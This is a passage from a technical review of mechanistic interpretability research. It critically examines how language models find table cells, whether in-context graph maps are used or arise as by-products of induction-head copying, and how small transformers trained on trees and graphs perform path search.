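Distance alone makes little difference, but extra pipes before the target reduce how often the model returns the original value by 46.4 points. We would expect this drop if the model counts pipes from the start of the row. An extra pipe turns Ben's row into `| Ben | | 52 | Rome |`, which leaves his age blank and puts 52 in the city column, so a model that counts should give 52 as Ben's city. The study doesn't report what the model returned instead of the original value, so we can't tell whether the wrong answers were the ones that counting predicts or whether the malformed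 row disrupted the model in some other way.

Ma and colleagues found that in wide tables written row by row, models tend to keep the right row but lose the column. This also fits the idea that models locate a column by counting pipes, since a long row has more pipes to miscount. But Ma and colleagues didn't look inside the models, and they could also lose the column if they had trouble linking a value to a distant header.

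### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researchers ranked attention heads by how much more they attended to the correct row header than to the others, and set the outputs of the top 20 to zero. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2%. Removing the top 20 heads in a similar ranking for column headers lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than the 13.8 points lost when 20 random heads were removed.

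The researchers conclude that the model finds rows by matching the name in the question with the name in the table, using a small number of dedicated heads, and that it finds columns in some other way. The collapse is much larger than removing random heads would cause, and 95% of the row heads are in layers 1 to 16, where the first stage takes place. But the kinds of errors don't fit this explanation well. If the model had lost only its ability to find the row, most of its errors should be values from the right column but the wrong row. Such values made up only about 31% of its errors (29.4% of all samples), compared with more than half of its errors (11.0% of all samples) when random heads were removed. So removing the row heads seems to have damaged much more than the choice of row.

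A common problem with ablation is that later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero from a head, so they can fail for reasons unrelated to what the head usually does. Replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the row heads, since damage in early layers affects everything that follows. The paper doesn't mention matching them this way.

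The column result shows that strong attention to the right header doesn't make a head important. Qwen3-4B may find columns without these heads, or it may have enough other heads that do the same job. Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities unless researchers remove larger groups of heads and see when accuracy breaks down.

### Steering by whole columns

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation instead of copying one from another run. The researchers took the activations of neighbouring column headers in layers 17 to 23 and averaged the differences over 100 samples. This gave them a vector $v$ for one step to the right. To move a header by $k$ columns, they changed its activation, and that of the token before it, to

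$$\tilde{h} = h + k\,\alpha\,v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the running table, one step to the right should make the model treat "age" as the header of column three and answer "Rome" when asked for Ben's age.

The study also computed a separate vector for each distance, from headers that are that many columns apart. These vectors gave the following effect scores:

| Shift in columns | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
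|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect score | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 1.079 |

Only the shift of four columns to the right clearly works. The others all score below 0.5, which is about what a model would get if it no longer preferred either column (assuming the logit differences in the two reference runs are similar in size). The shift of one column to the right, the simplest case, has the lowest score. If column positions were evenly spaced along a line, as the researchers argue, shifting four columns to the left should work about as well as shifting four to the right.

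The strength of the vectors is another difficulty. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 8, so if $v$ is the average difference between neighbouring headers, they shifted the activation by eight times that difference for each column. On an evenly spaced line, this would move a header by eight columns instead of one. The extra strength may be necessary because other tokens still carry the original column number. But bigger shifts are also more disruptive, and the study doesn't compare them with random vectors of the same length. Even a successful shift can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, which is a known source of false positives in this kind of experiment.

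The researchers also added vectors together. Two steps of two columns scored 1.238, against 1.079 for the single four-column vector. For moves to the left, the combined vectors scored between 0.357 and 0.370, against 0.367 for the single vector. They see this as evidence that columns lie in a linear space. But the vectors are differences between activations, so going from column one to column three and then from three to five gives the same total as going from one to five, even if the columns lie on a circle. The averages cover slightly different sets of columns, so the totals may not match exactly, but subtraction alone predicts close agreement.

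### Several cells and other models

The researchers reused the same tables with questions about 2 to 11 rows or 2 to 11 columns at once. Removing the same 20 row heads cut accuracy on questions about several rows from 81.8% to 0.4%, so the model needs these heads here too. This drop is expected because the model found a single value only 5.2% of the time without these heads, and these questions require every value to be correct.

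The study also claims that the model handles all the requested rows or columns in parallel, in a single pass. For columns, its evidence is that the same product of averaged queries and keys is high for each requested column. This doesn't rule out one-by-one processing, because the model runs a new pass for each token it writes and could look up each value only when it reaches it. Patching during the first token of the answer would show whether the later values were already present.

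The following table gives the accuracy of all five models and the approximate layers of each stage:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | First stage | Middle stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8 | 1-12 | 13-18 | 19-28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0 | 1-16 | 17-23 | 24-36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0 | 1-26 | 27-46 | 47-64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.8 | 1-11 | 12-14 | 15-28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 1-12 | 13-15 | 16-32 |

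The three Qwen models behave alike, but in the Llama models patches at table tokens have almost no effect in any layer. Patches affect the answer at the question's words in earlier layers and at the final token in later ones. The researchers suggest that Llama's final token retrieves the value directly from the table, without first marking the target cell. They still describe the three stages as common to all the models, although for Llama the middle stage is only a gap of three layers between the other two.

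If the table came before the question in the Llama runs, scores of zero at table tokens would be guaranteed, and there would be no difference between the model families to explain. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) replaces all the activations up to a chosen position at a given layer, which can reveal information spread over many tokens. Patching Llama's whole table in this way would show whether the table's activations contain any information about the question.

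Another difference the researchers see is that the products of queries and keys are negative in the Llama models. They suggest that Llama uses these heads to suppress columns rather than select them. But the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, a question about column two scores -3.1 with that column and between -3.6 and -5.0 with the others, so column two still gets the most attention of any column, as it would in Qwen.

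Steering worked to some extent in all four other models, with best scores between 0.847 and 0.891. The best shift was five columns to the right in Qwen3-0.6B but three to the left in Qwen2.5-32B, which again doesn't look like movement in equal steps.

### Counting or binding

A model could also connect 52 with Ben and with "age" without keeping a count. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They propose that the model adds one label, called a binding vector, to the activations for both Alice and France, and a different one to those for Bob and Thailand. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same label.

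To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which should exchange the labels. The main model was LLaMA 30B (accuracy for questions about the first and second person):

| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
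| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing. Making both exchanges matched the people and countries again and brought back the correct answers, whereas it would have made the results worse if the exchanges had merely damaged the activations. Random vectors left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. Feng and Steinhardt also gradually swapped the two people's positions in the rotary encoding, which had almost no effect, while moving the countries had a small effect. They found the mechanism in every large enough model they tested from two families, but they also describe a question-answering task in which models use a different mechanism.

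In a table, 52 would need to share one label with Ben and another with "age". This is compatible with counting, since the model might produce the column label by counting pipes. The binding account only requires distinguishable labels, whereas the cell-location study claims that the labels form an evenly spaced scale on which the same vector always leads from one column to the next. The uneven steering scores give little support to that stronger claim.

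The near-zero scores for cell heads don't contradict the binding account either, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the complete activation at a country in every layer rather than the outputs of 20 heads. Their double exchange would work well for tables. One could shift the header "age" by one column, so that the model answers "Rome", and then shift the cells in Ben's row by one column too. If the model matches headers to cells by their column labels, the answer should return to 52.

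*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models don't rely on position alone to retrieve connected items, such as a name and an age in the same row, and proposes two further mechanisms, lexical and reflexive. To find Ben's age, 52, a positional mechanism would store that Ben is in row two and return the age from that row. A lexical mechanism would return the age from whichever row contains the word "Ben". A reflexive mechanism would already have a pointer to the value 52 and would only need to find that value in the text.

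Patching could separate the three mechanisms. Suppose the running table has two more rows, with Eva aged 47 and Leo aged 61, and the question asks for Leo's age. A researcher then replaces the final token's activation with the one from a run on another table, where the question is about Ben, who is in the first row and aged 47. The copied activation must come from a layer where the model has found the row but not yet fetched the value. A positional mechanism would give 34, the age in the first row of the running table. A lexical one would give 52 and a reflexive one 47, while 61 would mean the patch had no effect. The effect scores in the cell-location study compare only two candidate values at a time, so they can't separate all three mechanisms.

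## Testing whether a model uses the graph it encodes

When a prompt lists a graph's edges, a model can answer many questions by finding the right line. To test whether models build an internal map of the graph, researchers leave out the list and show only a route through the graph, so the model has to infer the connections from the order of the words. They then look for the map in the activations and test whether the model's answers depend on it.

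### A map in the activations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, call this task graph tracing. They put 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", in random places on a 4-by-4 grid, where edges join horizontal and vertical neighbours. The prompt lists the words that a random walk along the edges visits, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, must continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. When the graph is a ring, the prompt lists randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead.

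To look for the grid, they averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. With enough text, the plot from layer 26 looked like the grid. In early layers, the words' ordinary meanings still had an effect. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

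The map doesn't always appear in the main components. When the nodes were the days of the week in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual weekly cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to continue the scrambled sequence.

Because a plot of two components leaves out most of the activation, researchers also measure how well the complete activations fit the graph. The usual measure is normalised Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours divided by the same sum over all pairs of nodes:

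$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for node $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Without the division, a model could reach zero by giving every node the same activation.

Suppose the activation for each node on the path a-b-c-d were a single number. If a, b, c and d are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The squared distances between all six pairs add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 20, so the energy is 3/20 = 0.15. If b and c swap positions, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and the total for all pairs is still 20, so the energy rises to 9/20 = 0.45.

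Activations that are all equally far apart would give 3/6 = 0.5 for this path, so 0.45 is close to the value for no structure. On a 4-by-4 grid, which has 24 edges among 120 pairs, equally distant activations give 0.20, and activations arranged as an evenly spaced grid give 0.0375. Comparing energies from different graphs therefore requires these reference values.

Park and colleagues prove that when activations have the lowest possible energy without collapsing, plotting their main principal components draws the graph. A clear plot and a low energy are therefore largely the same finding. The theory also predicts that words at the edge of the grid lie closer together than those in the middle, as they do in the plots. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word, but the lowest-energy arrangement already has this spacing. For the path, the lowest energy is 0.146,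 slightly below the 0.15 for even spacing, and reaching it requires moving a and d towards their neighbours.

As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours) began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first, which allows it to do the task. This order fits their conclusion, but it would also fit a single process causing both changes.

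They also ran a small causal test. They changed the last word's activation so that its values on the first two or three components matched another word's average, and checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word (% of cases):

| Change | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61 | 57 |
| Three components | 77 | 68 |
| None | 20 | 17 |
| Random vector | 17 | 16 |

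These directions affect the answer. Park and colleagues claim only that the directions have some causal role, and that caution is appropriate because the test doesn't show what information the model uses from them. It could be the current word's position on a map of the graph, or a record of which words have appeared next to it.

### Copying as a rival explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) makes the fullest case for the traces. An induction circuit, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), combines two kinds of attention heads. When "bird" follows "apple", a previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the activation at "bird". When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to "bird" because it carries this information, and raises the probability of "bird"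 as the next word. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer.

Park and colleagues had considered a simpler form of copying. They compared the model with a program that answers correctly as soon as a word has appeared once, which for $n$ equally likely words and a prompt of $l$ words has an expected accuracy of

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

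With 16 words, a model that copied perfectly after one exposure would already reach 96% after 50 words of text. In Arditi's reproduction, Llama 3.1 8B took about 1,000 words to reach 90%, so it doesn't copy this way. A version of the program that needs two exposures didn't fit either. But a circuit that becomes more reliable with every repetition would also improve slowly.

Arditi tested the circuit by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero:

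| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid was still visible in the plots. Removing 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid. A model can therefore represent the grid and still do badly at the task, as one would expect if the representation were a by-product of copying.

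Arditi also explains how previous-token heads could draw a grid by accident. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "apple" then contains some of "apple" and a little of each neighbour, so words that share neighbours become similar. This is easy to check on the path a-b-c-d. Give the four nodes unrelated vectors of length one, at right angles to each other, and add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

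```
      before           after
a     (1, 0, 0, 0)     (1,   1,   0,   0)
b     (0, 1, 0, 0)     (0.5, 1,   0.5, 0)
c     (0, 0, 1, 0)     (0,   0.5, 1,   0.5)
d     (0, 0, 0, 1)     (0,   0,   1,   1)
```

Before mixing, all squared distances are 2, and the normalised energy is 0.5. After mixing, the squared distances between neighbours are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and those between all pairs sum to 11. The energy falls to 2/11, or 0.18, most of the way to the minimum of 0.146, although the mixing computes no positions or distances. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round of mixing produced a clear 4-by-4 grid.

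Llama's individual activations also look mixed. In the plot, activations at "math" after "plane" tend to lie between the averages for the two words. But the toy model is much simpler than a real head, which transforms what it copies. A harder problem, which Arditi raises, is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. More averaging can't explain the delay, because the averages always cover the same number of recent tokens, so something in the model must change as the text goes on.

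A replication suggests that the map does contribute to the answers. In a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism*, Ransome (2026) removed the three directions that best captured the grid across ten walks over the same arrangement of words. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

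This result is compatible with copying too. If the grid consists of traces of previous words, then removing it takes away the information that induction heads need. The traces could be part of how the model finds the next word, even if the model never uses the map that they happen to form. (Three random directions out of 4,096 are also a weak control, because they normally contain very little of an activation.)

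### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, tried to separate copying from inference by giving Llama 3.1 8B prompts that alternate between 100-token stretches from two graphs, a 4-by-4 grid and a ring of 16 words. They conclude that the model both copies transitions and infers which graph the tokens come from. Their three kinds of evidence for inference vary in strength.

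Their curves of accuracy against prompt length suggest that the model needs more evidence to infer the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a preference for simpler graphs, since listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits and the ring's 16 take 64. Two graphs are too few to establish this, because another difference between the grid and the ring could also explain the result. For example, copying might favour the ring, because each word there has only two neighbours and each transition therefore recurs more often than on the grid.

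When both graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied half the text, the grid and the ring appeared in separate subspaces of the model's activations, at right angles to each other. A subspace is a set of directions within the activation, such as the two directions that make up a flat plot. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would produce a single blend of the two graphs. This is plausible, but they don't run the toy model on mixed walks, where each word would pick up traces of both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours. Their measure of fit, normalised energy, doesn't strengthen the argument either. It should fall as the fit improves, but in a related analysis of the ring it rose from 0.785 in a short prompt to 0.828 in a long one.

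They then patched the last token's activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended on the same word. The effect score, which here measures how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours on the grid, rose from 0.598 at layer 16 to 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

A score near 1 in the last layers is weak evidence about how the model chose the next word, because by then the activation mostly determines that word whatever the mechanism. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. The patch favoured these too, from layer 26 onwards. But the activation came from a grid prompt of 1,400 tokens, in which those pairs had almost certainly occurred many times, so the patch could have carried over words that the model had copied there.

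Their steering experiment has better controls. They averaged the last token's activation over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, took the difference and added it to the activation in new ring prompts. These are the effect scores at two strengths, averaged over layers 20 to 28:

| Vector added | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid minus ring | 0.087 | 0.449 |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 0.019 |
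| Same method, graph labels shuffled | -0.002 | -0.006 |

The random-vector control rules out general disruption as the explanation, and the shuffled-label control rules out an artefact of the averaging. Subtracting the vector moved the preference the other way, to -0.192. The model therefore has a direction that distinguishes grid prompts from ring prompts and influences its predictions.

It is less clear whether the direction represents "grid". A score of 0.449, like most of the scores for steering by columns, may only mean that the model no longer prefers either option. The vector might weaken the preference for ring neighbours without creating one for grid neighbours. For instance, it could make the model less certain, since words on a grid have more possible successors than words on a ring. Consistent with this, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found it much harder to steer the model towards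 grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never paired with the last word.

### Delaying the answer

Another approach is to give the model a task for which copying the next word isn't enough. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues did this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), with three Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and with OLMo 2 13B. The hidden graphs were 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it can be decoded but doesn't causally affect the response.

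The researchers' simplest experiment varied only the point at which the model has to answer. In one version, the walk is at the start of the model's own reply, so the model continues it directly. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separate its last word from the prediction. The researchers tested 1,000 random arrangements of words for each model and graph.

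They measured the map in both versions with normalised energy and with distance correlation, which compares distances between activations with the number of steps between words on the grid. For the path a-b-c-d, activations at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a distance correlation of 1, and activations at 0, 2, 1 and 3 give 0.4. The ratio between the two versions was close to 1 on both measures, slightly favouring the delayed version. Yet the models reliably named a valid neighbour when they could answer at once, and struggled when they had to wait, even with prompts of 1,500 words or pairs.

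The experiment is convincing evidence that a model can have an intact map and still answer incorrectly, but it doesn't show that the models used the map when they answered at once. In that version, the last token is the current word, which an induction head can use to find earlier occurrences. After a delay, the last token is a formatting mark, and the model has to retrieve the end of the walk before it can look up a neighbour. We would expect accuracy to drop in this way if the models had relied on copying all along.

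### Applying a rule to the graph

In the harder task of Lepori and colleagues, adaptive world modelling, the model has to apply a rule that it learns from examples. The walk is followed by pairs such as "Input: lime, Output: fig", in which the output is always two steps below the input on the hidden grid. The model has to give the output for a new word. The input and output of a two-step rule are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't solve the task by copying one transition. Other versions use one step down or, on the 5-by-5 grid, two steps down and one to the side.

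All four open models did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid. Even that is less impressive than it looks, because simple guessing does nearly as well. For the one-step rule, a program could pick any word that has stood next to the input in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate its accuracy:

| Graph | Guessing a neighbour (%) |
|---|---|
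| Line of 16 | 53.3 |
| Line of 25 | 52.1 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2 |

The two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid allows a different shortcut, ruling out words that have already appeared. The grid has only eight valid pairs, and no word belongs to more than one of them. Six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the new input is a 13th, which leaves three possible answers. Guessing among these is also right 33.3% of the time, so an accuracy of 40% is only about seven points better than this shortcut.

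The models could learn the rule itself. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some of them scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So their difficulty lay mainly in getting from the walk to the rule. Lepori and colleagues found a possible reason in the words' activations, which fitted the graph less well in the examples than they did for the same words in the walk.

They take this as a sign that the models don't carry the map over to the examples. Neighbour mixing predicts the same loss, because in the examples "fig" follows the label "Output:" instead of one of its neighbours. Some of the difference may also be noise. A 50-word window contains each of the 16 words about three times on average, whereas a word in the examples appears only once, so its average is less stable.

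Lepori and colleagues tested four models that write out their reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) with walks of 1,500 words. These models did better on lines, where some had reasonable accuracy for one-step and two-step rules, but not on grids, where accuracy fell sharply. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect once the prompt gave the coordinates, so learning the rule wasn't the problem for them either. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but a description counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places.

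Limiting written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but switching it off sometimes raised Flash's scores a lot. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples map one position to another, helped but did not make them perfect. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones have since done better on a similar task.

### Demonstrations and erasure

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave the models solved problems before the real one. Each demonstration has its own walk and its own examples of a two-step rule. It uses the same kind of graph as the final problem, but the words (here, fruits) are in different places, so its answers don't carry over. The demonstrations do show that the examples depend on the walk.

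Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters became more accurate on all five kinds of graph when given up to 32 solved problems as demonstrations. The graphs included a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). Accuracy also rose when the demonstrations used different kinds of graph from the final problem. Lepori and colleagues had found that demonstrations made little difference, but they had used only three, all with the same arrangement of words.

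The demonstrations didn't make the map any clearer. Matsutani and colleagues trained a version of the structural probe with two coordinates per word (four for the torus). It predicts an edge when two points are close together. The probe's score and the normalised energy both stayed about the same as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32. The baseline for the probe was random noise, which scores at chance. A stricter baseline would be random vectors, each mixed once with its neighbours, because a probe for edges should do well on those too.

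Adding demonstrations changed where in the activation the probe found the graph. Probes trained on activations recorded with demonstrations failed on activations recorded without them, and the two kinds of probe used subspaces with little overlap. The average activation also shifted in a direction nearly at right angles to the original subspace, but this means little by itself. In a model with 2,560 numbers per activation, a random direction makes an angle of about 88 degrees with any given two-dimensional subspace.

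The failure of the old probes is much better evidence of a change. Shifting every word by the same vector would not have affected these probes, because they depend only on the differences between words. The demonstrations must therefore have changed how the model encodes those differences.

To test whether the model uses this encoding, Matsutani and colleagues erased it. They took the method from amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, and from related work by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020. The idea is to make a model forget a property and see whether its behaviour changes. For a subspace $W$ that a probe has found, the new activation is

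$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi_W (h - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average over all words and $\Pi_W$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $W$. The formula replaces each word's values in the subspace with the average, so the words no longer differ there.

One round of erasure is rarely enough, because a model can store the same information more than once. Suppose the activations for the words in the path a-b-c-d store their positions as 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the first number and as 0, 2, 4 and 6 in the second. The activation for b might be (1, 2, 5), and the average over the four words (1.5, 3, 4). If a probe reads only the first number, erasure changes b to (1.5, 2, 5). The first number is now 1.5 for all four words, but the second still gives their positions. A new probe can read the second number, and another round of erasure then changes b to (1.5, 3, 5). Matsutani and colleagues ran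 20 rounds at every layer, which removes about 40 of the 2,560 dimensions when each probe uses two.

They compared erasing the graph with removing equally many random directions, scaled so that each word's activation changed by the same amount. This is a better control than Ransome's three unscaled directions. Erasing the graph lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing the random directions did, and the gap was larger with demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the last token also gave relatively more attention to the walk, and the words in the examples fitted the graph better, reversing some of the loss that Lepori and colleagues had seen.

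The comparison supports the claim that demonstrations make the models rely more on what the probe finds, although Matsutani and colleagues describe this use as partial. It doesn't show whether the models use a map. If the probe detects traces of neighbouring words, erasing those traces would also hurt a model that chains two copied transitions, from "lime" to a neighbour and then to that neighbour's neighbour. The random control can't rule this out because it leaves the traces in place.

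In another experiment, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models' accuracy was only slightly lower, so they depended little on the graph, and much of the improvement must have come from ruling out words that the examples had already used. The demonstrations also taught the models more than this elimination strategy. When a model answered with one of the three remaining words on the 4-by-4 grid, it was correct more than a third of the time, which is better than guessing. The gain was modest for Llama 3.2 3B and larger for bigger models.

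The order of the walk had a larger effect on three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, which had to answer with a single word. GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered the scores. These models use information about the graph, but researchers can't access their activations to erase anything from them.

A model could also score 80% without a map. Suppose a program knows every edge of the 4-by-4 grid, rules out the used words and picks at random among the remaining words two steps from the input. It would be right about 80% of the time without knowing which direction the rule goes. Larger grids with fewer examples would leave more words two steps away, and only a model that had worked out the direction could choose reliably among them.

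## Transformers trained only on graphs or only on tables

Nobody knows everything that a general language model learned in training. If Llama 3 finds a path through a graph, it may be following edges, copying pairs of words or using a pattern from the web, and a probe for distance could succeed in each case. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on a single kind of problem. They know every example the model has seen, and they can often write down the algorithms that would solve the problem. Each algorithm produces its own intermediate results. For example, one that works backwards from the goal has to find the node just before the goal, then the node before that. A probe can look for these nodes in the layers where they should appear, so it tests for a specific algorithm and not just a general property such as distance.

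### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this work in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node trees where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges, parent first, then gives the goal (always a node without children) and the root. The model must write the path from root to goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

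A smaller tree shows the difficulty:

```
edges: (d, g) (b, e) (b, d) (a, c) (a, b)
goal: g    root: a
```

The path is a, b, d, g. To write b, the model has to choose between b and c, and nothing in the edges that leave a tells it which of them leads to g. Going up from g requires no choices, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model climbs in this direction, one edge per layer:

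| Layer | What the head copies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each parent to its child's token, and the goal to the last token | d to g, b to d, a to b, and so on; g to the last token |
| 2 | The goal's parent to the last token | d |
| 3 | That node's parent to the last token | b |
| 4 | The next parent to the last token | a |

The climb has now reached a, where the path starts, so the next node must be b. "Deduction heads" perform this climb. They find the edge that ends in the current node and copy the node before it, whereas induction heads copy what comes after.

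Probing results support the first step. After layer 1, a linear probe at the child's token identified the complete edge with an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. At the parent's token, the score was only 0.19, as expected, because the causal mask prevents the parent's token from attending to the child's.

The test of the climb itself is causal scrubbing, a kind of activation patching in which the hypothesis predicts that nothing will change. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however different they are otherwise. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped outputs in this way and kept close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. (A head that the model ignored would also pass, so the test needs a companion in which the two trees have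 different nodes in that place.)

The limit is five edges because the first layer prepares the edges, leaving five layers for climbing. On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. If the last token holds the chain from g up to b, and a comma holds a chain from b up to a more distant ancestor, the model can join them at b. Replacing the activations at these spare tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths.

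The last two layers also use a rule of thumb that ignores the goal. Every edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except for edges that leave the current node, which don't count. Nodes already on the path also lose points. If each effect is worth one point and the current node is a, then b scores 2, c and d score 0, and the rest score -1. The rule picks b because b has children, and would still pick b if the goal were c. It works best on long paths because they leave few nodes for other deep branches.

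The input format helped the model somewhat by using different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which keeps the two roles distinct. The model trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists that run from the bottom of the tree to the top.

The limit of one edge per layer applies only to steps that the model doesn't write down. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that can find the path from the goal to the root by writing one node at a time, because the layer runs again for each node. The transformer can also produce the path from the root to the goal, in two stages.

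### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents, use a faster method than climbing one edge per layer. Given a start node and a goal node, the model has to name the next node on a path between them. It has six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

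In this method, each node's activation holds the set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, a node looks up a node at the far end of its own set and adds that node's set to its own. For the chain a→b→c→d→e, the sets grow like this:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | b | c | d | e |
| After one merge | b, c | c, d | d, e | e |
| After two merges | b, c, d, e | c, d, e | d, e | e |

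Each merge doubles the reach of *a*, from one edge to two and then to four, and in a longer chain a further merge would take it to eight. Brinkmann and colleagues' model has five layers for climbing, so merging could in principle cover 32 edges.

To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed each attention weight to zero or to a large value for each input. They kept the weights that mattered for the answer, then traced which earlier weights those depended on. They also replaced node names and positions in the input to work out what information made each token attend to another. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the final token. This held for almost all examples in trained models that solve the task well, but not in a model with random weights.

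That control makes the result convincing, but the criterion is lenient in that the analysis discards operations that don't fit the proposed algorithm, so they can't count against it. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could run other algorithms or rules of thumb alongside the merges.

Whether a model learns to search depends heavily on its training graphs. Ordinary random graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then built graphs in which simple rules of thumb fail and every search depth is equally common. A model trained on these was nearly perfect on all kinds of test graphs. When they capped the training depth at 12, the model could search to depths of 13 and 14 but no deeper. They attribute this to models often not merging the largest sets available, since nothing in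 training requires them to.

As graphs grew, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero, based on 14 training runs per graph size. With graphs capped at 31 nodes, larger models didn't reliably need less training to solve the task. Three or four layers were enough when models wrote out the search step by step, but these models still struggled on larger graphs.

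Merging needs few layers even on large graphs, so the models seem to fail at learning the algorithm rather than at running it. Saparov and colleagues suggest that greater scale won't produce robust search, though they say that much larger models, a better order of training examples or a different architecture might. Their models are tiny, so I would not infer much about current frontier models from these results.

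### Shortest paths from distances between edges

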